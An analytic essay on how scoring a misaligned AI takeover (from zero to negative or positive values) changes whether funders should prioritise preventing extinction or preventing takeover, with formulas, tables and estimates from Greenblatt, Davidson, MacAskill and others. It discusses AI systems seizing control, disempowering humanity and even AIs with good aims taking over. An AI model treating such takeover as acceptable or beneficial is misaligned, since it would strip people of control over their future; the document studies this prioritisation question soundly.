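# How the value assigned to misaligned AI futures changes the ranking of interventions against existential risk

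## What it means to score misaligned AI futures at zero

An existential risk is one that threatens to end the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) gives a similar definition. Researchers and funders trying to reduce these risks have to choose among options such as preventing engineered pandemics, making AI systems safer or slowing AI development. Many compare the options by estimating how much each adds to the expected value of the future. They often assign a value of zero both to human extinction and to the loss of control over the future to an AI system with the wrong goals. Zero is a natural score for a future without any intelligent life, but a future run by an AI system might contain a great deal, so scoring it at zero involves a judgement about its contents.

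The expected value of an action is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives saved, so by this standard it beats a project that is certain to save 50. Using this method requires a number for every outcome. Lives are easy to count, but someone has to choose the numbers for whole futures, and the choice depends on what they think matters.

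A common starting point in this field is longtermism. Forethought, a research organisation that publishes much of the philosopher William MacAskill's work on the subject, defines the strong form in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) as the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. A civilisation that lasted a billion years could hold so many more lives than the present one that the events of the coming century, even the deaths of everyone now alive, would make little difference to the total except through their effect on what follows. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill accepts that special obligations to the present generation also count, and that they generally favour work on survival, but he concentrates on long-term consequences. The score given to an AI takeover therefore depends mostly on its very long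 aftermath.

### Takeover, human extinction and total extinction

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. In Bostrom's early example of failure, someone asks a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control of the future.

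Humans may or may not survive an AI takeover. Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives human extinction as one example of disempowerment. Forethought describes a case where a superintelligent system creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people have conserved giant pandas.

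Human extinction is the death of all humans, while total extinction is the end of all Earth-originating intelligence, including AI. An AI takeover that killed everyone would probably not cause total extinction. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. Human extinction can also happen without total extinction when AI is not involved. MacAskill, who wrote that essay, thinks it more likely than not that some other species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived.

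This is awkward for anyone who believes that people today can predictably affect only whether a civilisation exists in the far future. If that were so, Forethought argues, preventing a takeover would not predictably improve the long run, because there would probably be a civilisation either way. Calling takeover bad in the long term requires the further judgement that the AI civilisation would be worse than the human-controlled one. MacAskill suspects that most readers will make that judgement. But it is a judgement about quality, so it could in principle assign the AI civilisation a value of 0.4 or −2 instead of 0.

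### Where the zero comes from

Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks leaves open whether an AI takeover scores zero. He sorted the risks into four groups and put badly programmed superintelligence in two of them. Under "bangs", it annihilates humankind. Under "shrieks", it takes over and carries out its faulty goals, so an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. The entry under bangs fits poorly, because a bang means the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the superintelligence would survive. A shriek could receive a wide range of scores. In a related case, where a human mind copied into a computer seizes control, Bostrom says the result could at worst be "worse than worthless".

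The zero comes in with a rule of thumb that Bostrom named Maxipok. As Forethought reports it, whoever pursues the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule mentions only a probability, but it is easy to work out which values would make it agree with expected value. Let *p* be the probability of an OK outcome. Suppose that OK outcomes are worth 1 on average, whatever anyone does, and that every catastrophe is worth the same amount *c*, which is less than 1. Then

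expected value = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*

Expected value rises with *p*, so the action with the highest chance of an OK outcome also has the highest expected value. This holds whether the value of a catastrophe, *c*, is 0, 0.3 or −5, as long as it is the same for all catastrophes. But under that condition, if total extinction is worth 0, then takeover is worth 0 too.

The case for treating catastrophes as alike is stronger if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that they do. Forethought describes a stricter version of this idea, which it calls Dichotomy and rejects. On that version, possible futures cluster either at low or near-zero value or at some very high value, with little in between, and no action can move an outcome outside the two clusters.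 If differences within a cluster are also tiny compared with the gap between the clusters, scoring a takeover the same as extinction loses almost nothing.

People still habitually group misaligned AI takeover with human extinction, though the argument for doing so has lapsed. MacAskill describes a prevailing approach that aims to avoid "roughly zero-value futures", under which he lists both risks. He keeps the grouping in his own scheme, which separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding such futures, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid them. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* he counts extinction from a biological catastrophe as not surviving, along with disempowerment by a "valueless superintelligence" that leaves humans alive. He thinks people often use "existential catastrophe" this way in practice. Calling the superintelligence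 "valueless" makes the score of zero part of the event's description.

### Three meanings of the zero

Someone who scores a misaligned AI takeover at zero may mean that such a future is worth exactly nothing, that it is worth little compared with the best possible future, or only that treating it like extinction keeps the calculation simple. Each of these claims needs a separate defence.

A score of zero, taken literally, means that a misaligned AI takeover has the same value as an empty universe. This fits a takeover in which AI systems without feelings spread through space making paperclips and nobody exists to benefit or suffer. Zero is harder to defend as an average over all kinds of takeover. Some of the AI systems might be conscious, some might keep humans alive and some might cause suffering, and the good and bad would have to cancel exactly. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better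 Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Philip Trammell say that, from many perspectives, a future involving misaligned takeover is very unlikely to have literally zero value.

The comparison with the best possible future is more plausible, and MacAskill and Trammell define it precisely. They measure an outcome's value as a percentage of the value of a best feasible future, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of their probability distribution over how valuable the future could be. They call an outcome "near-0" if it lies within 0.1 percentage points of zero on that scale.

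A human-directed future, one steered by humans or by successors they chose, may also be worth little compared with the best feasible future. MacAskill's illustrative figure for the future given survival is 10% of the value of a best feasible one. If a human-directed future has that expected value, a takeover worth 5% of the best feasible future would be half as good as what humans would achieve on average, even though it would be a nearly total loss relative to the best. A takeover worth 0.1%, at the edge of the near-0 band, would be worth a hundredth of the human-directed future. If the human-directed future were worth only 1%, the lowest figure MacAskill considers for the future given survival, that same takeover would be worth a tenth of it.

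As a simplification, the zero shortens a formula. MacAskill and Trammell begin with

EV(future) = P(survival) × EV(future given survival) + P(non-survival) × EV(future given non-survival)

and set the last factor to zero. The second half disappears, which leaves Surviving multiplied by Flourishing. With Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, the future is worth 8% of a best feasible one. Removing the whole risk to survival would add 2 percentage points, and making the future perfect given survival would add 72. The short formula makes that comparison easy.

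The zero score works because Forethought sorts futures by their value, not by who controls them. A takeover that leads to a future worth clearly more than near zero counts as "survival", though of poor quality. MacAskill (2025) concedes in a footnote to *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the series, that this can be unintuitive. He explains there that he and Trammell did not divide futures by human control because they find that line very blurry and because they think the expected value of the future after a loss of human control would not be approximately zero. They add that some people should be trying to raise that value. So a reader who takes only "takeover equals zero" from their work attributes to them something close to a claim they deny.

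### A model with three outcomes

A small model can leave the value of takeover open. Total extinction is worth 0, the human-directed future is worth 1, and a future under misaligned takeover is worth *m*. The expected value of the future is then

EV = P(human-directed) + *m* × P(takeover)

with no term for total extinction, because its value is 0.

The 0 and the 1 are conventions, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. Forethought notes that, for someone who maximises expected value, value is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding the same constant doesn't change any ranking. We can therefore choose two values freely, provided that the human-directed future is better than total extinction. Once those two are fixed, any value of *m* is a claim about what AI systems would do with the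 future and how much that would be worth.

Both 1 and *m* are averages. Human-directed futures include permanent dictatorships as well as near-ideal societies, and takeovers could be just as varied, so *m* = 0.5 does not mean that every takeover is half as good as every human-directed future.

The base case assumes a 5% chance of total extinction from causes other than AI takeover. If the world avoids that, the chance of misaligned takeover, *r*, is 30%. Takeover then has an overall probability of 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5%, which leaves 66.5% for a human-directed future. These figures are illustrative. Forethought cites an extinction risk of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting. The philosopher Toby Ord put existential risk from all sources this century at 16%, about half of the base case's 33.5% for total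 extinction and takeover together.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Contribution at *m* = 0 | Contribution at *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total extinction | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned takeover | 28.5% | *m* | 0 | 0.1425 |
| Human-directed future | 66.5% | 1 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Expected value | | | 0.665 | 0.8075 |

The future looks better by 0.1425 at *m* = 0.5 than at *m* = 0, but this alone gives no reason to prefer one intervention to another. A ranking depends on how much each intervention changes the total, and most interventions change it by moving probability between outcomes. What a move is worth depends on the difference in value between the outcome that loses probability and the one that gains it:

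- One percentage point moved from total extinction to the human-directed future adds 0.01, whatever *m* is.
- One percentage point moved from takeover to the human-directed future adds 0.01 × (1 − *m*). That is 0.01 at *m* = 0, 0.005 at *m* = 0.5 and 0.015 at *m* = −0.5.
- One percentage point moved from total extinction to takeover adds 0.01 × *m*. That is nothing at *m* = 0, a gain of 0.005 at *m* = 0.5 and a loss of 0.005 at *m* = −0.5.

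Setting *m* to 0 therefore fixes the second and third of these amounts before anyone assesses an intervention. Takeover becomes exactly as bad as total extinction, so exchanging one for the other gains or loses nothing. If the zero applies to every takeover individually, and not only to their average, it also removes any difference in value between a takeover that leaves billions of minds in misery and one that leaves them content. Efforts to make a takeover less cruel would then have no value in this calculation, even if they succeeded.

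## Choosing the zero point, the unit and a range of values

A value for *m* depends on the choice of zero point and unit. In the three-outcome model, total extinction is 0 and the expected human-directed future is 1. Published estimates often use a different zero or unit, so copying a figure without converting it can give *m* the wrong size, or even the wrong sign. Estimates still differ on a common scale, because they reflect different views about what AI systems would do with the future and about what would be good.

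### An empty universe, or one with aliens

In *Eric Neyman's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Neyman asked people who work on alignment whether a misaligned AI creates a world that "rounds to zero" by their values. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compared control by a misaligned AI with two possible zero points. He thought it considerably better than a universe in which nobody ever makes heavy use of the resources beyond our galaxy. He thought it probably somewhat worse than having no space-faring civilisation from Earth, because aliens might use those resources if we didn't.

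The two comparisons differ only if someone else would colonise space after extinction. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* lists non-human animals, extraterrestrials and uncontrolled AI as possible colonisers after human extinction, and suggests that these futures may be worse in expectation than colonisation by humanity's descendants. After total extinction, only the extraterrestrials would remain. MacAskill and Trammell, in their paper for Forethought, think there is perhaps a 50% chance that alien civilisations would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did.

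They measure value by how much better or worse intelligent life from Earth makes the universe. Total extinction then scores 0 whether or not aliens exist. Every other future's score depends on what aliens would have done without us. A civilisation that takes a galaxy from aliens who would have used it well gets credit only for the improvement, and if it uses the galaxy worse than they would have, its score for that galaxy is negative.

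For now, let an empty region of space be worth 0 and a human-directed one 1. Suppose that aliens would eventually use half of the resources within reach of a civilisation from Earth, and would get 0.7 times as much value from each unit as a human-directed civilisation would. The half loosely follows the even bet above. The 0.7 is the middle of a range from a separate discussion, in which Greenblatt guessed that handing the universe to aliens would keep 50–90% of the value of human control. Extinction is then worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If a misaligned AI would get 1/6 from the same region and keep the aliens out, its takeover is worse than extinction by about 0.18, although it is better than emptiness.

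To put this on the model's scale, where extinction is 0, let *a* be the worth of the AI's future compared with an empty region and *e* the worth of what aliens would do after extinction. Then

*m* = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

In the example *m* is −0.18/0.65, or about −0.28.

The result depends on assumptions about aliens, and some estimates are much higher than one half. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* separates two claims. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that space-faring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity creates one. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that humanity's civilisation would produce about as much value as the others. A later part of the same series, *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, tests the saturation claim and arrives at the figure in its title. It calls the reasons for the similarity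 claim preliminary. They start from the mediocrity principle, the assumption that our own case is typical.

Riché's 84% discount on preventing extinction applies only under evidential decision theory, which judges an action by everything it would be evidence for, including what similar agents elsewhere do. He does not apply the same discount under causal decision theory, which counts only what the action causes. Readers who reject evidential decision theory therefore have no reason to adopt the figure.

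The table shows *m* for the same AI future, worth 1/6 compared with emptiness, under different assumptions about aliens.

| Share of resources aliens would use | Value they would get from each unit (human-directed = 1) | Worth of what follows extinction, *e* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 0.7 | 0.175 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.35 | −0.28 |
| 84% | 0.7 | 0.588 | −1.02 |
| 84% | 1 | 0.84 | −4.2 |

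The AI does exactly the same thing in every row. Its score falls to −4.2 because it displaces a better future and because the unit shrinks, not because the future it creates is full of misery. If aliens would recover 84% of the resources and use them as well as humans, a human-directed future is only 0.16 better than extinction. A loss of 0.67 is about 4.2 times that.

All these rows assume that whoever leaves Earth keeps aliens out entirely. An AI that took over and then stayed in the solar system would displace almost no aliens. MacAskill and Trammell assume for simplicity that civilisations that expand and meet would, on average, split evenly the resources that each would have used in the other's absence. In the example with aliens using half, the AI would then hold three quarters and the aliens one quarter. The region would be worth 0.75 × 1/6 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.30, against 0.35 after extinction.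 Takeover would still be worse than extinction, but by 0.05 instead of 0.18.

### Moving the zero to a worthless AI

Aliens also affect the product of Surviving and Flourishing that MacAskill and Trammell use for the value of the future. Let *f\** be the value of a best feasible future before anyone takes aliens into account, *f* the expected value of the future and *A* the fraction of our resources that aliens would use in our absence. Without aliens, Flourishing is *f*/*f\**. With aliens who use resources about as well as we do, it becomes

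(*f* − *fA*/2) / (*f\** − *fA*/2)

The amount subtracted is the value that aliens would have created with the resources we take from them. If *f* is 10% of *f\** and *A* is one half, Flourishing falls from 10% to 7.7%. (The formula appears to leave out the resources that humans would give up in the even split. Including them brings the figure down to 6.9%, so the direction doesn't change.)

A worthless AI that spreads and displaces good aliens leaves the universe much worse than extinction would have, so its takeover scores well below 0. Since Surviving means avoiding futures of about zero value, such a takeover would technically count as survival. MacAskill and Trammell point this out, and they don't want to win the argument for Flourishing by relabelling the prevention of AI takeover as work on Flourishing.

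For comparisons with this kind of takeover, they therefore move the zero to a takeover by AI systems that spread through space, have no sentience and pursue some valueless goal such as producing paperclips. If a somewhat valuable AI and a human-directed civilisation would both claim the same share of the resources as the worthless AI, the value of whatever aliens do with the rest cancels out, and the AI future scores 1/6 however many aliens there are. Extinction's score still depends on the assumptions about aliens. In the example, it is 0.35 if aliens get nothing once Earth's civilisation expands, and 0.23 with the even split.

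The choice between these zeros doesn't affect any ranking, provided that every outcome is scored from the same one. Someone could easily mix them by accident, for example by giving extinction a 0 because no civilisation from Earth is left to make a difference, and then giving takeover 1/6 because that is its value compared with empty space. If aliens are likely, those scores are on different scales, and using them together makes takeover look better than extinction when it may be worse.

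The base case assumes that nobody else would use the resources, so all the zero points are the same. Anyone who expects aliens can convert *m* with the formula above.

### What counts as one

MacAskill and Trammell use the best feasible future as their unit and count a future as near-0 if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. They first defined survival as avoiding anything that would lock in a future of exactly zero value. But the value of the future after a misaligned takeover would probably not be exactly zero, so preventing a takeover would not have counted as work on survival. Arguably, almost everything longtermists now do would have counted as work on Flourishing instead. To avoid this odd result, they replaced the definition with "survival\*", which means that nothing has happened to essentially guarantee a near-0 future.

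Let *h* be the expected value of a human-directed future as a percentage of the value of a best feasible future. A takeover worth *m* in the model is then worth *m* × *h* on their scale. The values of *h* in the table below are 10%, which they use as an illustration, and 50%, 5% and 1%, which are from their range of reasonable estimates for Flourishing.

| Human-directed future as a share of the best feasible, *h* | Edge of the near-0 margin, as a value of *m* | A takeover with *m* = 1/6, in percentage points |
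|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.17 |

A takeover worth a sixth of the human-directed future lies outside the margin in every row. It would count as near-0 only if the human-directed future were worth less than 0.6% of the best feasible one. A takeover with *m* = 0.05 is outside the margin in the first three rows but inside it in the last. Someone can therefore move a takeover from "survival" to "existential catastrophe" without changing any belief about AI, by becoming more pessimistic about how close humans would come to the best feasible future.

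The margin applies to individual outcomes, while *m* is an average over them, so the base case's *m* does not by itself determine the probability of survival. Suppose *h* = 10% and *m* = 1/6. If every takeover is worth exactly a sixth of the human-directed future, they all count as survival\*. Surviving is then 95%, since only total extinction doesn't count, and Flourishing is 7.5%, because the takeovers lower the average. But *m* would be the same if five takeovers out of six were worthless and the sixth were as good as a human-directed future. Surviving would then be about 71% and Flourishing 10%. In both cases, the future as a whole is worth about 7.1% of a best feasible one. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of takeover and on its average value but report risks to survival of 5% and 29%.

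Neyman uses a similar unit in a later post. He gives a 75% chance of no AI takeover and, without takeover, a 20% chance that the future goes extremely well. He thinks that most of the future's value lies in the worlds that go extremely well, and that locking in a good-but-not-great world adds comparatively little. If an extremely good world is worth 1 and any other future without takeover is worth 0, the average future without takeover is worth 0.2. In this unit, an *m* of 1/6 becomes about 0.03. Neyman's own calculation leaves out the value of takeover, but this small value is still a sixth of the average for a future without takeover.

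### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt uses yet another unit, a future run according to the values he would hold after careful reflection. He guessed that control by humans in general would lose about a third of that value, which leaves 2/3. He then said that he would probably like AI values less on reflection, so the figure for AI control would be more like 1/9. He doesn't make clear whether 1/9 is the part lost or the part kept, but it must be the part kept, because losing only 1/9 would make AI control better than human control, which contradicts the reason he gave. Dividing 1/9 by 2/3 gives *m* = 1/6. Using 1/9 directly as *m* would make it a third too low.

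The figure is consistent with another he gave in the discussion about aliens, where he put the value of a future under AIs that take over at perhaps 10–30% of the value under human control. He said he was extremely unsure of both figures. He had spent about a day comparing AI takeover with human control, and he doubted that all the people he would defer to had spent a combined three working years on it.

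He favours human control more because of what people might do with time to think than because of what they want now. He expects that if humans controlled the computing resources beyond our galaxy, more than half would be used according to the results of careful and broadly altruistic reflection. He argues that people tend to reflect and learn, and that those who don't are unlikely to care about using resources on that scale. Very rich people already give a reasonable fraction of their wealth to altruistic causes, and much of the rest goes on status goods, which would use few of these resources. Someone who doubts that this reflection will happen should assign a lower value to the human-directed future. Since that value is the unit, *m* would rise even if they valued the AI-directed future no more than before.

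The fractions of 2/3 and 1/9 leave out acausal trade, although Greenblatt thinks perhaps half of the value of misaligned AI control comes from it. Acausal trade is a hypothetical bargain between agents who can never communicate or affect each other. Each works out what the other wants and provides some of it, expecting the other to reason and act the same way. An AI with no interest in human values might then spend some of its resources on things we would value, because a distant civilisation values them too and would do something for the AI in return.

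If acausal trade supplies half of the value of AI control, AI control is worth 2/9 instead of 1/9 in his unit. Human control might gain from trade as well, so *m* doesn't necessarily double. It would be 1/3 if human control gained nothing, and 2/7, or about 0.29, if human control gained the same absolute amount as AI control. Readers who think acausal trade will never happen can keep *m* at 1/6.

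### The case for a negative average

Another commenter asked why Greenblatt expected these values to be positive at all. This commenter's own best guess was that control by misaligned AI has negative expected value, though they gave no figure. They held this view partly because they had some sympathy for suffering-focused ethics, which gives special weight to preventing suffering.

Greenblatt replied that he saw no strong reason to expect extreme harm. He mostly expects AI systems to produce roughly nothing of value, with some chance of something good. He thinks the suffering they cause as a side effect would be far smaller, per unit of computation, than the good an AI could produce if it were trying to. He allowed that the worst use of a given amount of computation might be about five times as bad as the best use is good. That ratio matters little if almost nobody aims for the worst use,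 but a small chance of an AI that does could offset a good deal of ordinary value.

The two also disagreed about distant civilisations. The commenter worried that a misaligned AI might compete with better-intentioned civilisations to manipulate vulnerable AI systems elsewhere, and that its influence on the rest of a very large universe could outweigh any good it did here. Greenblatt thought it unlikely that extortion would capture more than 5% of usable resources and guessed that gains from trade were worth about twice that, though he was wildly uncertain about both. He added that if our region is a small part of everything, others have correspondingly little reason to care what happens in it, so its smallness alone doesn't make the AI's influence elsewhere matter more than what it does here.

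Neither side has much evidence about bargains with civilisations that nobody has observed. The disagreement about suffering is easier to work with, since it depends on how likely various uses of computation are and how much weight suffering deserves. Even if they agreed on every forecast, the two sides could still disagree about the sign of *m*, because one gives more weight to suffering.

### Which AI would be in control

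*m* applies only to worlds where an AI has seized control, and an AI that does so is unlikely to be typical. The kind of future that present AI systems would create is therefore a poor guide to *m*. Greenblatt argues in his answer to Neyman that a takeover would mean humans had failed to give the AI values that stop it from seizing power, which should lower expectations of its other values. In his other discussion, his opponent denied that takeover is strong evidence of bad values, and complained that nobody had defined takeover clearly enough to say.

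Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human, partly because developers reward them for being helpful, honest and kind, while evolution often rewarded selfishness. But he is much less certain about AI values than about human ones. If only systems with values below some threshold seize power, this uncertainty means that their values could be very bad. An AI that took over might then use the future worse than a human who did, even though he expects AI systems to have better values on average.

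Davidson then qualifies this picture, arguing that whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts human control and respects rules, and only partly on its long-run aims. Even an AI with excellent aims might take over to pursue them. Takeover is therefore strong evidence that training failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that it failed to give the AI good aims.

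Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 60% of the AI systems that might take over have fairly good aims and would create a future worth 0.4, and that the rest would create one worth 0. The average across all these systems is 0.24, before accounting for which of them seize power. The table keeps the total chance of takeover at 30%, as in the base case, and varies how a system's chance of taking over depends on its aims.

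| Chance that an AI with good aims takes over | Chance that an AI with bad aims takes over | Share of takeovers by AIs with good aims | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 20% | 45% | 40% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 67.5% | 10% | 0.04 |

The middle row is close to Davidson's moderate update. In the last row, an AI's aims largely determine whether it seizes power, and *m* falls to a sixth of the average for all systems. The AI systems are equally good in every row.

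The starting average is also open to doubt. Davidson based his optimism on the models of early 2025 and warns against simply extrapolating from them, because future systems may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward productivity and success. He thinks AI systems with the resulting drives might waste large parts of the future, but still expects them to have varied goals and create a lot of value by human standards. He presents the essay as a rough research note.

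Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, but this doesn't give a value for *m*. He compares AI takeover with one person or a small group seizing the world, and human-directed futures also include ones in which power stays widely shared. An AI takeover could therefore be better than a dictator's and still be worth far less than 1. His view is also controversial. A commenter under the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people on that forum had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

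### A range to work with

Few other numbers are available. The commenter who argued with Greenblatt about aliens gave a short list, but said that little thought had gone into it. Aligned AI systems built tomorrow would achieve 100% of the value and unaligned ones 15%, which implies an *m* of 0.15. If both came a century later, the figures would be 50% and 25%, which implies an *m* of 0.5. The implied *m* is higher in the later case mainly because the commenter cares a great deal about the people and communities that exist now, many of which will be gone in a century whoever is in charge. So *m* depends partly on who is doing the valuing, and it can change with the date of the takeover.

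When no intervention in a calculation affects *m* itself, a person who is uncertain about *m* needs only its average. Someone who gives a 50% chance to 0, 30% to 0.5 and 20% to −0.25 can use 0.1 throughout. But two funders with different ethical views have no agreed way to average their numbers. To learn whether their disagreement affects what they should fund, they need to try several values and find where the ranking changes.

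If we ignore aliens, a range from −0.5 to 0.5 covers all the figures that Greenblatt and his opponent gave. It also allows for the view that the average is negative, although nobody in that exchange estimated how negative. Greenblatt's 1/6 is a reasonable central case, mostly because he explained his reasoning and the figure is near the middle of his own 10–30%. The range should extend higher for anyone persuaded by Matthew Barnett's case for valuable AI successors, and lower for anyone who expects aliens to make good use of the universe (below −1 on the 84% estimate).

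## Preventing extinction compared with preventing misaligned takeover

A funder with a value for *m* can compare work that prevents total extinction, such as deflecting asteroids, with work that prevents misaligned takeover, such as alignment research. If extinction and takeover both score zero, removing a percentage point of extinction risk is worth less than removing a point of takeover risk, because a world saved from an asteroid could still be lost to misaligned takeover when advanced AI arrives.

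### The gain from one point of probability

In the three-outcome model, moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to the human-directed future gains 1 − *m*. (All the gains here are in hundredths of the value of a human-directed future, to avoid writing 0.01 each time.)

Preventing a point of total extinction takes one more step. In the base case, 30 of every 100 worlds saved from extinction later fall to a misaligned AI, and the other 70 reach a human-directed future. Since extinction is worth 0, the whole average value of the saved worlds counts as gain:

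gain from preventing takeover = 1 − *m*

gain from preventing extinction = (1 − *r*) + *rm*

With *r* at 0.3, the two compare as follows.

| *m* | Gain from preventing takeover | Gain from preventing extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

At *m* = 0, preventing a percentage point of takeover risk is worth 43% more than preventing a point of extinction risk, although the two disasters are equally bad. This difference depends on the model's assumption that a human-directed future has already escaped both. If a civilisation that had aligned its AI systems still faced a large risk of extinction, the value of worlds saved from takeover would also have to be discounted for that risk, and the 43% would shrink.

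Raising *m* narrows the gap from both sides. Takeover becomes less bad, so there is less to gain by preventing it. A world saved from extinction also becomes more valuable, because the 30% chance that it falls to an AI costs less. The gains are equal when

1 − *m* = 1 − *r* + *rm*

which gives a break-even value of *m* = *r*/(1 + *r*). In the base case that is 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. Below it, a point of takeover prevention is worth more. Above it, a point of extinction prevention is.

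Greenblatt's range of 10–30% for the value of AI control falls on both sides of this line. The ratio is 1.23 at *m* = 0.1 and 0.89 at *m* = 0.3, so anyone who shares his uncertainty should regard preventing extinction and preventing misaligned takeover as close to equal in value per point.

The break-even value also depends on the chance of takeover.

| *r* | Break-even *m* | Ratio at *m* = 0 | Ratio at *m* = 1/6 | Ratio at *m* = 0.5 |
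|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.23 | 1.43 | 1.11 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.91 |

The more likely someone thinks AI takeover is, the stronger their case for preventing takeover rather than extinction, because worlds saved from extinction are less likely to end well. But the break-even value of an AI-directed future is never more than half the value of a human-directed one. Someone who thinks an AI-directed future would be at least half as good should therefore prefer reducing extinction risk by a point to reducing takeover risk by a point, however likely they think takeover is. Even if an AI took over every world saved from extinction, each would still have at least half the value of a human-directed future, and preventing a takeover would add at most the other half.

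A "point" here means a percentage point of overall probability. An alignment project that cuts *r* from 30% to 29% lowers the overall probability of takeover by only 0.95 points, because in 5% of cases extinction happens before the project can matter. The correction is small in the base case, but it would be large for someone who expected extinction to come first.

### Costs and the size of each risk

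The comparison so far ignores cost. With *m* at 1/6, preventing takeover is the better use of money as long as removing a point of takeover risk costs less than 1.11 times as much as removing a point of extinction risk. This limit is 1.43 times at *m* = 0 and 0.59 times at *m* = 0.5, a difference of a factor of about 2.4. MacAskill and Trammell suggest in their Forethought paper that problems which seem at all tractable often fall within roughly two orders of magnitude of one another in tractability. If costs per point vary by anything like a factor of 100, a funder may learn more from estimating them than from refining *m* within this range.

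Those costs depend partly on the sizes of the risks. Removing a percentage point is probably easier from a 28.5% risk of takeover than from a 5% risk of extinction, where one point is a fifth of the total. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional reductions. Cutting both risks by a tenth removes 2.85 points of takeover risk and 0.5 points of extinction risk. The reduction in takeover risk is then worth 6.3 times as much as the reduction in extinction risk if *m* is 1/6, and 3.4 times as much if *m* is 0.5. The break-even value of *m* rises from 0.23 to 0.83.

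Even that may overstate the case for extinction prevention, because 5% is a high estimate for the end of all intelligence from Earth. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) is a written discussion of such estimates, hosted by Tremlett on the EA Forum, a site about how to do the most good. A participant posting as finm put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill tentatively gave a 1–5% chance that extinction becomes inevitable this century, which is a broader event because the extinction itself could come later. He had in mind a disaster that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no species capable of technology evolves again and life dies out within a billion years or so.

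If the extinction risk is 1%, *r* stays at 30% and *m* is 1/6, cutting takeover risk by a given proportion is worth 33 times as much as cutting extinction risk by the same proportion. Preventing total extinction would then be a low priority unless it were unusually cheap.

How much other people will spend also matters, because their money uses up the cheapest opportunities. MacAskill argues in the symposium that there is a huge latent demand for preventing extinction. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them. Christopher Clay doubted that this figure reflects public feeling, and Tremlett said government departments use it for much smaller trade-offs. Their objections to the trillion-dollar figure seem right, but people plainly want to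 avoid being killed. That desire would support work against a pandemic or an AI that would kill people, regardless of its effect on the distant future, but would give less support to preventing a takeover that left people alive and comfortable.

### Catastrophes that kill every human

An asteroid, a pandemic or an AI could each kill everyone alive today, but their long-run consequences could differ greatly. To value preventing any of them, a funder needs to know both what would follow the catastrophe and what would happen if it were prevented.

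An asteroid that permanently ended all intelligent life on Earth fits the extinction formula. Preventing a point of that risk gains 0.75 when *m* is 1/6. An engineered pandemic would also fit if nothing intelligent ever replaced us. But a human virus would probably not harm other species, and Forethought points out that they would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve higher intelligence and a culture that accumulates knowledge.

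Suppose there is a 50% chance that another species builds a civilisation with the same prospects as ours, including a 30% chance of losing control to its own AI. The world after the pandemic is then worth 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so preventing the pandemic gains only the remaining 0.375. Preventing a percentage point of takeover risk would be worth 2.2 times as much as preventing a point of extinction risk from the pandemic, and the break-even value of *m* would rise to about 0.57.

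MacAskill thinks that such a recovery is more likely than not. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, disagreed in the symposium. He finds it plausible that evolution has no general tendency to produce a cumulative technological culture like ours, and that another lineage would be very unlikely to develop one. If so, human extinction through an engineered pandemic might be the main way for intelligent life from Earth to end. If the chance of recovery is 5%, preventing the pandemic gains 0.71, nearly as much as preventing the asteroid. The long-term case for pandemic work therefore depends a good deal on how likely evolution is to produce another technological species.

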